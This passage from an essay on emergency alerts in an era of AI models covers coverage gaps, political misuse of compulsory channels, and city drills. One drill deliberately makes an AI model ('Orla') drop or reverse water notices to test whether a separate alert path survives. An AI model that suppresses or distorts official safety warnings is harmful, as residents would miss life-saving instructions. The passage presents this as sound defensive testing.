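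Each part of the package leaves some people out. Deaf residents can't use the radio, some people can't read the card, and recent arrivals may never have received one. Free radios do little for people who don't speak the station's language, as the tornado warnings in Saragosa showed. The city could record its standard instructions in its five or six most common languages and recruit volunteers who speak them. Tourists and commuters would mostly depend on the phone alert and the people around them.

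### When governments misuse a channel

A channel that people can't switch off is attractive to politicians. The day before the second round of Poland's presidential election in July 2020, the government used its emergency text messages to tell people that voters over 60, pregnant women and disabled people could go to the front of the queue. The information was true and the pandemic gave a reason to send it, but opponents pointed out that older voters favoured the incumbent.

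Overusing emergency alerts does damage even without a political motive. Just before 5 a.m. on October 4, 2024, phones across Texas sounded an alarm about a man suspected of shooting a police officer in a small Panhandle town, hundreds of miles from most of the people it woke. The FCC received thousands of complaints. People who turned off such alerts in response may miss the next one, whatever it is about.

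US law already limits the federal gateway to disasters, terrorism, other threats to public safety, and tests. Rules for AI-mediated channels could borrow that limit. They could also require every message to name its sender and expire after a fixed time, and require the government to publish each one in a permanent log that courts and journalists can inspect. Most importantly, the rules should only let an authority add its own message, because an authority that can also remove other people's posts could hide the evidence that its warning was wrong. In Hawaii in 2018, a rule to pass alerts through unaltered would have put the false missile warning at the top of every assistant and feed in the state, and residents would have had even more need of Tulsi Gabbard's tweet saying it was a false alarm.

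Some governments will ignore any safeguard. In a country where officials already use the media to mislead the public, a compulsory channel into every chatbot could do more harm than a faulty summariser, and independent local radio would be a better investment.

### Drills

Truby wants joint exercises that combine floods of disinformation, AI model failures and breakdowns in several sectors. Full Fact recommends stress tests with published findings. A city can start with something much smaller.

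The office could announce a test a week ahead, then send a different harmless word through each channel on a Saturday. The phone alert might carry "heron", the radio "copper" and the school notices "maple". On Sunday the office would ask 1,000 randomly chosen residents which words they came across. With that sample, a result of 50% would be accurate to within about three percentage points, if the people who answer resemble those who don't. The office could also count the residents who report only "heron", who would have received nothing if the phone alert had failed.

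Residents will not behave in a test as they would in an emergency, and announcing the test makes every channel look more effective than it is. But if only 4% of people heard the test word on the radio, the city would learn that it had paid for a studio that reaches few people.

The agreement with Orla's operator needs a different test, on a copy of the system that the public can't reach. Engineers make the model drop or reverse every notice about water, and the office then sends a water notice. If the box on the test phones still shows the exact text, the path is separate enough to survive that fault. Somebody outside the company should choose the fault and keep it secret from the team that runs the alert program. Staff should also time how long it takes to reach a person at the company who can switch off the summaries, preferably at 3 a.m. on a Sunday.

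A last exercise tests whether the channels can be deceived. A tester calls 98.5 FM with a convincing imitation of the duty officer's voice and says the water is safe. The presenter passes the test by hanging up and calling the emergency office on the direct line. The station's manager has to know about the test in advance and be able to stop it, since Hawaii's false alert began with a surprise drill.

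Drills can reveal shared weaknesses that planners missed. On September 10, 2020, Germany held its first nationwide warning day since reunification. Too many authorities sent alerts through the same system at once, and the message reached people's warning apps about half an hour late. Many towns had no sirens as a backup because they had dismantled them after the Cold War. The interior ministry called the test a failure. Ten months later, floods killed more than 180 people in western Germany. The government decided to introduce cell broadcast only after the floods.
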